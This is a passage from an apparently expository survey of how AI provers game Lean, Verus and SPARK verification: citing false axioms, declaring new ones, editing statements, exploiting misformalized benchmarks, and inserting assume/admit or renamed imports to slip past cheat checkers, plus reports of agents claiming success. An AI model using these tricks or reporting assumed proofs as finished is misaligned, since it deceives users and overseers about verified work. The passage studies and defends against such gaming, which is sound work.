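Supporters of the tactic point to computations that the kernel cannot handle. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean's compiler, argues in the December thread that compiled code can run the same program several orders of magnitude faster. His main example is a certificate from a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true. If the formula cannot be made true, the solver may produce a certificate of hundreds of megabytes. Lean can run a checker on the certificate, but a step-by-step trace for the kernel to verify would not help, because it would be just as unmanageable.

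The Lean manual largely accepts this argument for specific tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. Such a tactic relies on a lot of compiler and library code, but that code is fixed and people have vetted it. A proof author who uses `native_decide` directly can choose the computation and add new replacements.

In *idea*, Meiburg (2025) proposes a version of the tactic that ignores user-supplied replacements. He reports that some mathematicians refuse all proofs that use the tactic, and he thinks they object mainly to the replacements, not to the size of the compiler. His version would remove the easiest way to derive a contradiction, but it would not prevent mistakes in the compiler.

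Voss guessed that fully verifying the compiler might take tens of millions of dollars of labor, and Böving said the developers did not want to repair a proof every time they changed the compiler. Böving considered a separate, trusted engine for fast computation more realistic. Making the kernel faster also carries risks. Carneiro noted that its growing list of built-in operations had already led to two soundness bugs.

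Kim Morrison responded to the case for `native_decide` by recommending that AI developers turn it off by default. She expected new automation to handle the small calculations for which models mostly use it. Her advice seems right for benchmarks and training, because the reported model proofs mostly used the tactic for small base cases, and the replacement trial suggests that banning it there does little more than make proofs longer. The argument about huge certificates is good, but a project that needs a large computation can permit the tactic and state that its result depends on the compiler.

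Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, does not allow `native_decide`. In May 2025, its automated checks did not yet enforce this rule, and *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025) proposed a check that would. Damiano Testa asked whether the check should look for the axiom that `native_decide` adds instead of the tactic itself. Looking for the axiom would be safer because other tactics can use the same mechanism without `native_decide` appearing in the proof.

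### Axioms that were already there

A model can misuse an axiom without adding one, since it can cite any axiom already in the environment, including one from an imported file.

An early case comes from Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Graph2Tac* (2024) tested several provers on software packages that were not in their training data. Each prover predicted the next tactic, and a search procedure combined the predictions into proofs. After the tests, the researchers discovered that three of the packages contained inconsistent axioms. Developers use such axioms temporarily, for instance to skip a proof they intend to write later. One package, `tlc`, had an axiom, `skip_axiom`, that stated `False`.

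The prover that represented definitions without their names used `skip_axiom` to "prove" 192 of the 500 test theorems in `tlc`, or 38.4%. A version that also used names did this for five theorems, and a third version, which did not compute representations for new definitions, did it for 25. The axiom accounted for most of the nameless prover's large apparent advantage over the named one on this package. The researchers left `tlc` out of their main comparison of success rates.

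The gap between 192 and five plausibly comes from whether the prover could see names. *Graph2Tac* notes that without names, two definitions with the same structure receive the same representation. One of the training packages contained another axiom asserting `False`, called `ignore_generator_proofs`. The nameless prover probably could not tell `skip_axiom` apart from it, and so may have used `skip_axiom` the way the training data used `ignore_generator_proofs`. The named version could use the different names to distinguish them.

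The models learned to predict tactics from existing proofs, without any reward, and the search stopped when it found something Coq accepted. Jason Rute, who worked on *Graph2Tac*, recalled the case in Jiang's thread about DeepSeek-Prover-V2. He said his team had merely failed to check for an axiom of `False`, and found the behavior of DeepSeek's model "much more crazy". For the harness, though, the `tlc` axiom was the more serious of the two problems, because it gave a working proof of every theorem in the package and didn't require a rare combination of tactics.

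Lean benchmarks have had the same weakness. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 releases of five benchmarks as part of a wider audit of faulty problem statements. They recorded 199 findings of unsound axioms, all in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. These were half of the 398 defects in the audit that a machine could certify. The audit did not search provers' solutions for these axioms, so it shows how much of ProverBench was open to this shortcut but not how often models used it.

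The remedy that Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose is to ban axioms from benchmark files and write each problem as a definition:

```lean
def Problem : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n * n % 4 < 2
```

This definition names the claim without asserting that it is true. A solver still has to prove `Problem` and cannot do so by citing the definition.

Lean problems are usually posed with `sorry` in place of the proof, which creates a less obvious version of the same flaw. Lean adds the unproved statement to the environment, so a later theorem can cite it, just as `result` cited the unfinished `helper` in the earlier example. Lean warns only at the task statement, where the harness treats a warning as normal.

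Whether a model can exploit this depends on how the harness assembles the file. If the model's proof replaces the placeholder, the model can no longer cite the task as an unproved fact. If the harness puts the answer below the task, or keeps many unsolved problems in one file, the model can cite any statement above its own.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the command `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment. They also say it prevents `native_decide`. That can only be true of the problem's own declaration, because the model writes its answer as a separate theorem, where it can use any tactic the harness permits. Lean's comparator instead keeps `sorry` in its task files and rejects answers that depend on `sorryAx`.

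### Axioms that models declare

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan, describes models adding their own axioms. The share of attempts that passed rose sharply around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The report attributes this to a harness that checked only whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could edit everything else. The researchers identified nine kinds of cheating, including declaring a false axiom and deriving the theorem from it.

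They then wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original problem, and resumed training from step 80 with the stricter check. To measure the difference, they had a model from each run attempt the same 1,024 training problems:

| Condition | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
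| The theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The parser also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model was far ahead by the original standard, but by the stricter one it solved little more than half as many problems as the other. The figures do not separate the nine kinds of cheating, so it is unclear how many of the 713 proofs that failed only the last check used an axiom. The repaired run still cheated sometimes, and 203 of its 702 otherwise acceptable proofs failed that check.

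Searching the source text for the word `axiom` does not reliably catch added axioms. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, reports a submission that generated its axiom while Lean was processing the file, so the word never appeared in the text. The service still rejected the proof because its verifier checks which axioms the finished theorem depends on, regardless of how they were added.

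*LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models write proofs for Lean to check, uses both a text search and an axiom check. The text search rejects answers that contain `sorry`, `admit`, `unsafe`, an import or a new axiom. If the proof compiles, the system then runs `#print axioms` and rejects any proof that depends on an axiom outside its accepted set. The text search is useful mainly because it takes little compute and gives the model a clear reason for the rejection.

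Another option is to limit what the model can submit. Leni Aniva, who develops Pantograph, a Lean interface for AI agents, warned in Jiang's thread that a model allowed to submit whole files could cheat by adding axioms. Pantograph is designed for agents to send individual tactics, so they have no place to declare an axiom. `native_decide` would still need a separate rule because it is a tactic.

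The instructions for *LongCat-Flash-Prover* forbid custom axioms but allow the model to use axioms already present in the problem. On a benchmark like ProverBench, a model could follow that rule and still "solve" a problem by citing an unsound axiom in the file. Accepting only proofs that use Lean's standard axioms would prevent this, but it would also reject legitimate proofs that need an assumption the problem's author wrote as an axiom. Problem authors can avoid this conflict by stating such assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem, where the kernel treats them as part of the statement and reviewers can see them.

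## Lean proofs of the wrong theorem

An assumption written as a hypothesis is visible, but someone still has to read it. A Lean proof can pass the kernel, use only the standard axioms and still prove a different theorem from the one its user wanted. This can happen because the model changed the statement it was given, or because it proved that statement as written when the statement already didn't match what the user meant.

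### Statements that the model changed

Suppose a harness poses the earlier fact about squares for all natural numbers:

```lean
def Square (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k * k
theorem task (n : Nat) (h : Square n) : n % 4 < 2 := sorry
```

A proof of the original theorem treats even and odd k separately. A model could avoid this by adding the hypothesis `n < 2`, or by weakening the conclusion to `n % 4 < 4`, which holds for every number. It could also replace `k * k` in the definition with `4 * k`, so that a "square" is any multiple of 4 and the remainder is always 0.

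Lean accepts all three files because it compiles each one without comparing it to the original. `#print axioms` reports nothing unusual either, since none of the edits adds an axiom. A harness that compares the theorem's text with the original would catch the new hypothesis and the new conclusion, but it would miss the changed definition because that edit leaves the theorem's text the same.

Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions another trick, putting inconsistent variables before the theorem. Lean's `variable` command declares names and hypotheses that later theorems can include without restating them, so a hypothesis such as 2 = 3 can become part of a theorem without changing the theorem's text.

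*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a prover edits the statements it is given during reinforcement learning. The method trains two models against each other. A composer merges two known problems into a harder one, another model translates the result into Lean, and the prover writes 16 proofs. The prover earns rewards for accepted proofs, while the composer earns more for problems that the prover can solve but rarely does. In a run without a penalty for edits, the share of proofs that modified the statement rose from 42.94% at step 0 to 74.11% at step 4, as the prover simplified the statements. These shares include rejected proofs, so they do not measure how often Lean accepted a proof of a modified statement.

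Wang and colleagues penalized edits to the theorem statement rather than banning them, because they expected a strict ban to suppress the provers' learned ability to correct themselves as they reason. They cut the reward for an accepted proof from 1 to 0.5 if it changed the statement, and they reduced the composer's reward in proportion to the share of proofs with edits.

The prover's penalty is weaker than it looks. The training algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for the 16 attempts and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose 15 attempts fail and earn 0, while one passes and earns r. The average is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16, so the successful attempt scores

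(r − r/16) ÷ (r√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9.

Because the r cancels, if an edited proof is the only success, training reinforces it as strongly at half reward as it would reinforce an honest proof at full reward. The penalty on the prover matters only when honest and edited proofs of the same problem both pass. On problems that the prover cannot solve honestly, the only deterrent is the composer's penalty, which makes such problems less common. A harness that gives edited proofs no reward would remove this incentive, and a model that suspects an error in a statement could still report it without replacing the statement.

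Checking only that the theorem is unchanged is not enough. In the Meituan run described earlier, the original harness made this check, yet most of the proofs it accepted failed the later, stricter check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists tampered definitions and special compilation contexts among the ways a file can compile without matching the original statement, and the stricter check looks for these too.

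Mechanical comparison needs a trusted copy of the statement, which somebody has to write. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to complete the formalization of another of Paul Erdős's problems, number 367, but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI. In Rute's thread, Alexeev called misformalization, meaning a Lean statement that does not match the intended claim, the biggest problem when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

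### Erdős problem 124

In an earlier case, from November 2025, Aristotle proved a statement that was weak from the start. It was problem 124 on a website where Thomas Bloom collects the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours.

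The problem starts with different whole numbers, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers in order, including the zeroth power of each, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The problem is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from such a list, with no entry used twice.

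Brown's criterion, a known result, settles the question. If a list in increasing order starts with 1, and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To check the condition, let x be the next entry. For each base d, let dᵉ be the smallest power not yet in the list, so dᵉ is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums come to at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries.

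This argument depends on having 1 in the list. In the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the sums may use only powers from some chosen exponent upward. This excludes 1, so Brown's criterion no longer applies. Aristotle's proof does not address that version.

People have disagreed about where the mistake lay. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call problem 124 a misformalization that went undetected until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from Brown's criterion. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's site, and even slightly stronger. Bloom confirmed that Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections in 1997, in the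 discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started with *Erdos 124 AI Solution*.

The Lean translation was therefore probably sound, and the weakness came from the source. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but he called this speculation. He also gave a reason to doubt it, which was that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument. This suggests that Erdős and his colleagues had overlooked it.

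Bloom compared the proof's difficulty to that of a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the question in the 30 years it was open. AI has since solved much harder Erdős problems without such help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Google DeepMind announced that an agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems on its own. According to Quanta Magazine, the DeepMind team attempted only problems that already had formal statements, so the value of such results depends on how accurate those statements are.

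### A period of zero

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once contained a statement with a more basic fault. The original problem, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is *ubiquitous* if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n nonempty words are ubiquitous.

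For n = 1, the word aabaab… is an example. It has minimal period 3, which is greater than 2, and the single letter a is ubiquitous because aa, ab and ba all occur.

The early Lean version described the period with three hypotheses about the infinite word W:

```lean
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)                          -- N is greater than 2^n
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)                -- N is a period of W
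(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')   -- no smaller number is
```

`Function.Periodic W c` means that W(z + c) = W(z) at every position z. A minimal period is the smallest *positive* number with this property, but the last hypothesis covers every natural number below N, including 0. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. N is greater than 2ⁿ, so 0 is less than N.
2. By `hW'`, 0 is therefore not a period of W.
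3. But W(z + 0) = W(z) at every position, so 0 is a period of W.

A proof therefore needs only one line:

```lean
exact (hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN) (by simp)).elim
```

Here `by simp` proves that 0 is a period, and `.elim` derives the conclusion from the contradiction. The proof uses no facts about ubiquitous words, so it would also work if the theorem claimed that there were a million of them, or none.

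Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a longer, model-generated proof with the same idea, along with the corrected hypothesis, which excludes zero:

```lean
(hW' : ∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The word aabaab… satisfies all three hypotheses after this change, since neither 1 nor 2 is a period. Finding one such example is a good test for any theorem with several hypotheses, because nothing can satisfy contradictory hypotheses. CombiBench has since fixed the problem.

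### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such defects in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. People have translated, corrected and repackaged some of these benchmarks many times, and papers often do not state which version they used. The audit covered 13 variants, including seven of miniF2F, with 10,318 problems in total, counting copies separately.

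The researchers wrote 12 automatic checkers in Lean. One tries to find specific values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but violate its conclusion. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Most of the rest look for risky arithmetic, because Lean assigns values to operations that mathematicians leave undefined. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and issues a warning if it fails.

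In one FormalMath problem, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers makes a true claim false. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and claims that M lies strictly inside N. This is true in ordinary arithmetic because the second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M and also the number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. The first six values of the second expression are then 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 and 17, so N no longer contains 2, which is in M.

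The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a serious defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. Half of those 398 were the ProverBench axioms discussed earlier. The full FormalMath set, by far the largest, accounted for 3,250 of the findings. These counts are not error rates, because the audit counted defects again in each copy of a benchmark, and many warnings concern harmless arithmetic.

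The checkers also miss errors that can't be found without understanding the original problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. A reader would notice the omission only by comparing the Lean statement with the problem in words.

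### How defects move scores in both directions

A defect can also make a problem impossible to solve. In another CombiBench problem, the original statement was that 997 points in the plane always have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them, with no requirement that the points be distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so no prover could have proved the statement.

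To measure the effect of such errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. All 20 were originally unprovable, and neither prover tested solved any of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The defects had therefore made both provers look slightly weaker than they were, but both still failed on most of the corrected problems, so impossible statements explain only a small part of their failures on this set.

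The opposite effect appears in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. Its corrected edition, ProofNet#, repairs statements that were weaker than the originals, and the provers in the study succeeded less often on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report only the direction of this change, not its size.

One textbook exercise in the audit became too weak when it was stated in Lean. The exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. For prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides the size of the group. The Lean version does not require p to be prime or to divide 312, so a prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup with a single element then qualifies, and it is always normal. Requiring p to be prime would not be enough, since p = 5 gives the same trivial subgroup.

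These effects can cancel out in the total score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 10 are impossible and 10 are trivial. A prover that solves half of the 80 sound problems gets those 40 plus the 10 trivial ones, so it scores 50%, the same as its success rate on the sound problems. A weaker prover that solves a fifth of the sound problems gets 16 plus 10, or 26%. The provers' success rates on the sound problems differ by 30 percentage points, but their scores differ by 24.

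### Language models as reviewers

Reading thousands of statements is slow for people, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of it. In one test, models had to decide which of 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench were real problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.3% of the time, GPT-5.2 81.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.5%. These scores are only modestly better than the 76% a model would get by calling every warning real, since people had labeled 42 of the 55 as real.

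The harder test used 92 problems, many of them with known errors. For each problem, a model read the original wording and the Lean statement and decided whether they showed each of six types of error, which makes 552 decisions in all. These are the results with extended reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Flash | 65.2% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
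| GPT-5.2 | 54.6% | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Claude found 87% of the real errors (its recall), but only about 30% of its reports were correct (its precision).

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Judging by the figures, the correct answer was "yes" in only about 15% of the decisions, so a reviewer that always answered "no" would be about 85% accurate while finding no errors. The models are more useful than their accuracy suggests, if a person checks what they report. They were best at noticing wrong definitions and missing conditions, and much worse at noticing errors in how the Lean statement encodes the problem's logic, such as contradictory hypotheses. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

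The researchers recommend running the automatic checkers first, then a language model, and leaving the final decision to a person. A prover may be the better tool for detecting contradictory hypotheses, because a proof of the contradiction is never a false alarm.

### Cheating or discovery?

The best reason to regard a proof from a defective statement as a discovery is that it can expose the defect. Aristotle correctly answered a question as Erdős had published it, and revealed an omission that nobody had noticed since 1997. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI work on the Erdős problems also exposed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480 (m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0). The model didn't have to tamper with anything in any of these cases. Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses is also a normal method of proof, and a model that receives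 only the Lean statement may have no way to know what its author meant.

The counterargument is that CombiBench exists to measure whether a model can solve combinatorics problems, and the one-line proof about period zero contains no combinatorics. A harness would still count it as a solved olympiad problem. In training, it would receive the same reward as a real solution, and the model could learn to search the hypotheses for mistakes before trying the mathematics. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when the model receives the original wording alongside the Lean statement, as many provers do, because it could then notice that the two do not match.

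Whether a model reports the defect seems more important than whether it uses it. A mathematician who found the contradiction in the CombiBench problem would tell its authors and not claim to have solved it. Most harnesses record only success or failure, so a model has no way to report a defect. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers suggested testing AI systems on all of Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, and reporting misformalized statements separately from successes and failures. A training harness could use the same three categories. It could reward a model for proving that a statement's hypotheses are contradictory, remove the problem from the score and return it to its author for repair.

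## Assumptions and skipped function bodies in Verus proofs

Verified programs usually depend on unverified code, such as the operating system or Rust's standard library, so Verus gives programmers several ways to assume a fact without proving it. Language models have used these features to pass verification when they could not write a proof.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) tested models in *VeruSAGE-Bench* on 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people had verified with Verus, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task is to write the proof for one function. The researchers deleted the original proof annotations, kept the specification, and put everything the function depends on into a single file. The tasks are large for the field, with an average of 498 lines of specification per file and 54 lines of annotations in the original developers' proof.

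In the simpler of the two main setups, the model worked in a general coding agent, where it could edit files and run commands until it stopped on its own. Its short prompt included an instruction not to cheat. It could run Verus, search Verus's standard library, `vstd`, and run a separate cheat checker that looks for tampering with the task. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 81%, Claude Sonnet 4 64%, GPT-5 50% and o4-mini 17%.

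### What each cheat does to the proof

The cheat checker has to be separate because Verus, in its normal mode, treats an assumption as a legitimate instruction. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which describes a way to produce training data for Verus provers, prints a model's answer that shows the problem. The function should return true if every number in a list is below a threshold `t`. Slightly tidied, it reads:

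```rust
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures result == (forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t),
{
    for i in 0..l.len() {
        if l[i] >= t { return false; }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
    true
}
```

The program is correct. If the loop finishes without returning, every element is below `t`, but Verus needs a loop invariant to prove this. The model assumed the conclusion instead of proving it, so the postcondition follows immediately.

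As in the earlier `Max` example, the assumption would hide a bug. If the comparison were `l[i] > t`, the function would wrongly return true for the list [5] and the threshold 5, and Verus would still accept it.

The Verus guide lists this and other typical cheats. Each of them would work on `below_threshold`:

| Cheat | In this example | Why Verus reports success |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Assume that every element is below `t` | Verus uses the condition without checking it |
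| `admit` | Put `admit()` after the loop | It has the effect of assuming a falsehood, from which everything later follows |
| `external_body` tag | Tag the whole function | Verus reads the specification and skips the body |
| Axiom tag | Add a lemma that every list is below every threshold, and call it | Verus accepts the lemma without a proof |
| Changed specification | Require the list to be empty | The proof is valid, but for an easier task |
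| Changed program | Replace the loop with recursion that is easier to verify | The new program meets the specification, which does not cover speed or memory use |

A skipped body can do more damage than its position in the file suggests. Verus counts any proof function with the `external_body` tag as an axiom, so a model could write:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn all_below(l: &[i32], t: i32)
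    ensures forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{ }
```

The lemma's body is empty, and its claim is false for most lists. `below_threshold` can now call `all_below(l, t)` after the loop, and this looks like an ordinary lemma call, so a checker that examined only the target function would miss the cheat. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), a case study in which a coding agent verified several related Rust implementations, found weak specifications hidden behind `assume` statements and behind lemmas of this kind, which Verus reported as verified.

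Verus checks that every verified caller meets a function's precondition, so a stronger precondition would normally cause errors in callers that don't meet it. In a VeruSAGE file, however, Verus verifies only the target function and assumes the specifications of all the others, so a model could add an impossible precondition without making any caller in the file fail.

### How often the models cheated

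Yang and colleagues report how often three of the models cheated when they did not have the checker:

| Model | Cheated without the checker | Cheated after the prompt suggested the checker | Solved with the checker and `vstd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% of tasks | Under 1.5% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | Under 1.5% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | Under 1.5% | 50% |

14% of 849 tasks is about 119 cheats, and 1.5% is fewer than 13. A harness that only ran Verus could have counted many of the 119 as solved.

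Some cheating remained after the prompt mentioned the checker. According to Yang and colleagues, it happened when a model could not find the proof and used `assume`, `admit` or an axiom in place of the missing part. This fits the Verus guide's remark that models cheat a lot on difficult proofs.

Difficulty also complicates the comparison between models. Yang and colleagues call Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 more honest than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.5 may have had fewer occasions to cheat. With the checker and the library, Sonnet 4 left 36% of the tasks unsolved and Sonnet 4.5 left 19%. If all the cheating occurred on those tasks, Sonnet 4 cheated on 39% of them and Sonnet 4.5 on 37%. The real shares are probably lower, since both models solved fewer tasks without these tools, but the two are still about equal after allowing for that.

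GPT-5, by contrast, failed half the tasks but cheated on only 2% of all tasks, or at most one in 25 of its failures. It also stopped much sooner. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, it ran Verus about five times per task, compared with 17 for Sonnet 4. The Verus guide remarks that GPT-5 seems to know its own limits and that some users may find this appealing. When a model stops early, the task remains unsolved, but Verus rejects the file and so correctly reports the failure.

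It is less clear how much the checker helped models find real proofs. Yang and colleagues reran the whole benchmark without the checker or the `vstd` library. With both, GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks, Sonnet 4 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 9% more. The library probably accounts for a good part of this, because the models searched it for lemmas and for examples of Verus syntax. The checker could plausibly help too, by reporting that a proof is still incomplete when a model adds an `assume`. Verus alone would report no errors, which gives the model no reason to keep working. Yang and colleagues observed that the two tools together often kept GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 from giving up early, and average time per task rose by 53% and 21% respectively. Separating the two effects would take a run that removed only the checker.

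### Why a search for forbidden words is not enough

The Verus guide suggests a text search for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom`, but this search misses `external_fn_specification`, a tag that attaches an unproved specification to a function. Verus's overview of trusted components includes this tag.

The exact form of the search matters as well. Rust lets a program import a function under a new name:

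```rust
use vstd::prelude::admit as finish_proof;
```

The model can then call `finish_proof()`, and a search for `admit(` finds nothing. A search for `admit` alone would catch the import. Parsing the file instead of searching it solves some of these problems, but Rust macros generate code during compilation, and a parser that runs before then may treat an assumption inside a macro as plain text. It is better to check in Verus, which analyzes the program after Rust has expanded the macros and matched each name to its definition. The Verus reference page *Attributes* mentions a `--no-cheating` mode that flags `assume` statements.

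Searches also produce false alarms. A search for `assume` would flag `assume_specification`. Verus' *assume_specification* explains that this feature gives Verus a specification for a function it does not otherwise know, such as one from another Rust package. Programmers need some feature like this to use existing libraries. For example, Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* shows that a programmer who wants to use Rust's `swap`, which exchanges two values, can either wrap it in a function with the `external_body` tag or use `assume_specification` to state what it does. `vstd` already contains many such specifications, so even a legitimate proof that uses Rust's standard library usually relies on some of them.

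*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* lists `assert(false)` as an assumption keyword, which seems to be a mistake. `assert` makes Verus prove a condition, and Verus can prove `false` only where the known facts contradict one another, so `assert(false)` is a normal way to end a proof by contradiction. Sonnet 4.5 used this line in a valid proof of a lemma for the operating system in VeruSAGE, and a flat ban on it would reject that proof.

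A ban on `external_body` would be even worse for VeruSAGE, because its task files rely on annotations that make Verus skip function bodies. The checker therefore has to compare the answer with the task. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a check that searches both files for assumption keywords to find any the model added. The check separately compares the specifications' syntax trees, which can reveal a changed clause even if the model added no keyword. However, in VeruSAGE's second setup, in which a planning program directs the model step by step, the checker sometimes rejected correct or promising proofs.

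Ignoring assumptions that were already in the task is safe only if they are true. In VeruSAGE they mostly should be, because they come from functions that people had already verified. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had less assurance in *TLA-Verus*, where they translated thousands of specifications into Verus from TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. They ran Verus on each task with an empty proof and discarded any task that passed. This removed 145 of the 6,070 tasks that a conventional program translated and 1,235 of the 13,608 that language models translated and judged provable. The test catches contradictory assumptions if the solver finds the contradiction by itself, but a model might find one that takes several steps to derive.

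When evaluating models, Strelbytska and colleagues also limited what a model could change. The model returned only the body of the unfinished proof function, and the harness inserted it into the original file. This prevents a model from weakening a specification or editing the program, but it could still write `assume` in the body, so the harness also has to check the returned text.

### Unfinished proofs and false specifications

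Verus programmers often write `assume` themselves while working on a proof. Yang and colleagues found 17 functions in the operating system whose human-written proofs were complete except for one or two assumptions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of them when given these partial proofs, but only six when starting from nothing. A partial proof with a clearly marked gap is therefore useful, although a model that reports one as finished is cheating. The guide recommends asking models for intermediate results so that a person can take over.

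Some lemmas also can't be proved because they are false. One unfinished lemma in the operating system stated that if you remove the first element of any nonempty sequence, the rest does not contain that element. The sequence [1, 1] is a counterexample. After several failed attempts, Sonnet 4.5 identified the problem and proposed a version restricted to sequences without duplicates. It found five lemmas in the same file that needed adjusting, and human experts confirmed all five. If a harness had required proofs of the original lemmas and provided no way to report an error, a model could have passed only by cheating.

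Strelbytska and colleagues give the model such a way out when they search for proofs by letting it declare that a property is false. Because the model could also use this claim to escape a hard proof, a second model reviews each claim, with instructions to push back and check the counterexample. In one run the reviewer rejected the claim, and the first model went on to prove the theorem. Only a separate program, running under its own user account, can accept a finished proof, and it does so after the reviewer has approved the proof and it has passed the mechanical cheat checks. In VeruSAGE, by contrast, the model is prompted to run the checker itself, so a harness that relied on that request alone would still let some cheats through.

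### The same behavior in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar case outside Verus. At secunet, a German security company, coding agents wrote and verified cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, passes proof obligations to SMT solvers much as Verus does. The project used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, both newer than the models in VeruSAGE. By the end, GNATprove had proved 49,280 obligations.

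The agent worked in a loop, writing the code, its specification and the proof annotations, then running tests and GNATprove. GNATprove reported each obligation it could not prove, often with a counterexample, and the agent tried to fix the cause. A human supervisor reviewed the work and suggested directions but wrote no code or proofs.

During the first attempt at ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers, some proof obligations kept failing. The agent suppressed them with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's assumption statement, and reported success. GNATprove's list of errors omits assumed obligations just as it omits proved ones, so this feedback gave the agent no reason to prefer a real repair. Human reviewers caught the assumptions.

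GCC's *Pragma Assume*, a manual page from the GNU compiler project, explains that `pragma Assume` is for facts about the program's environment, such as the size of an integer type on a particular machine. The compiler can turn the pragma into a check that runs with the program, so a false assumption would show up if a test reached it. Verus removes `assume` statements before compilation, so ordinary tests cannot check them.

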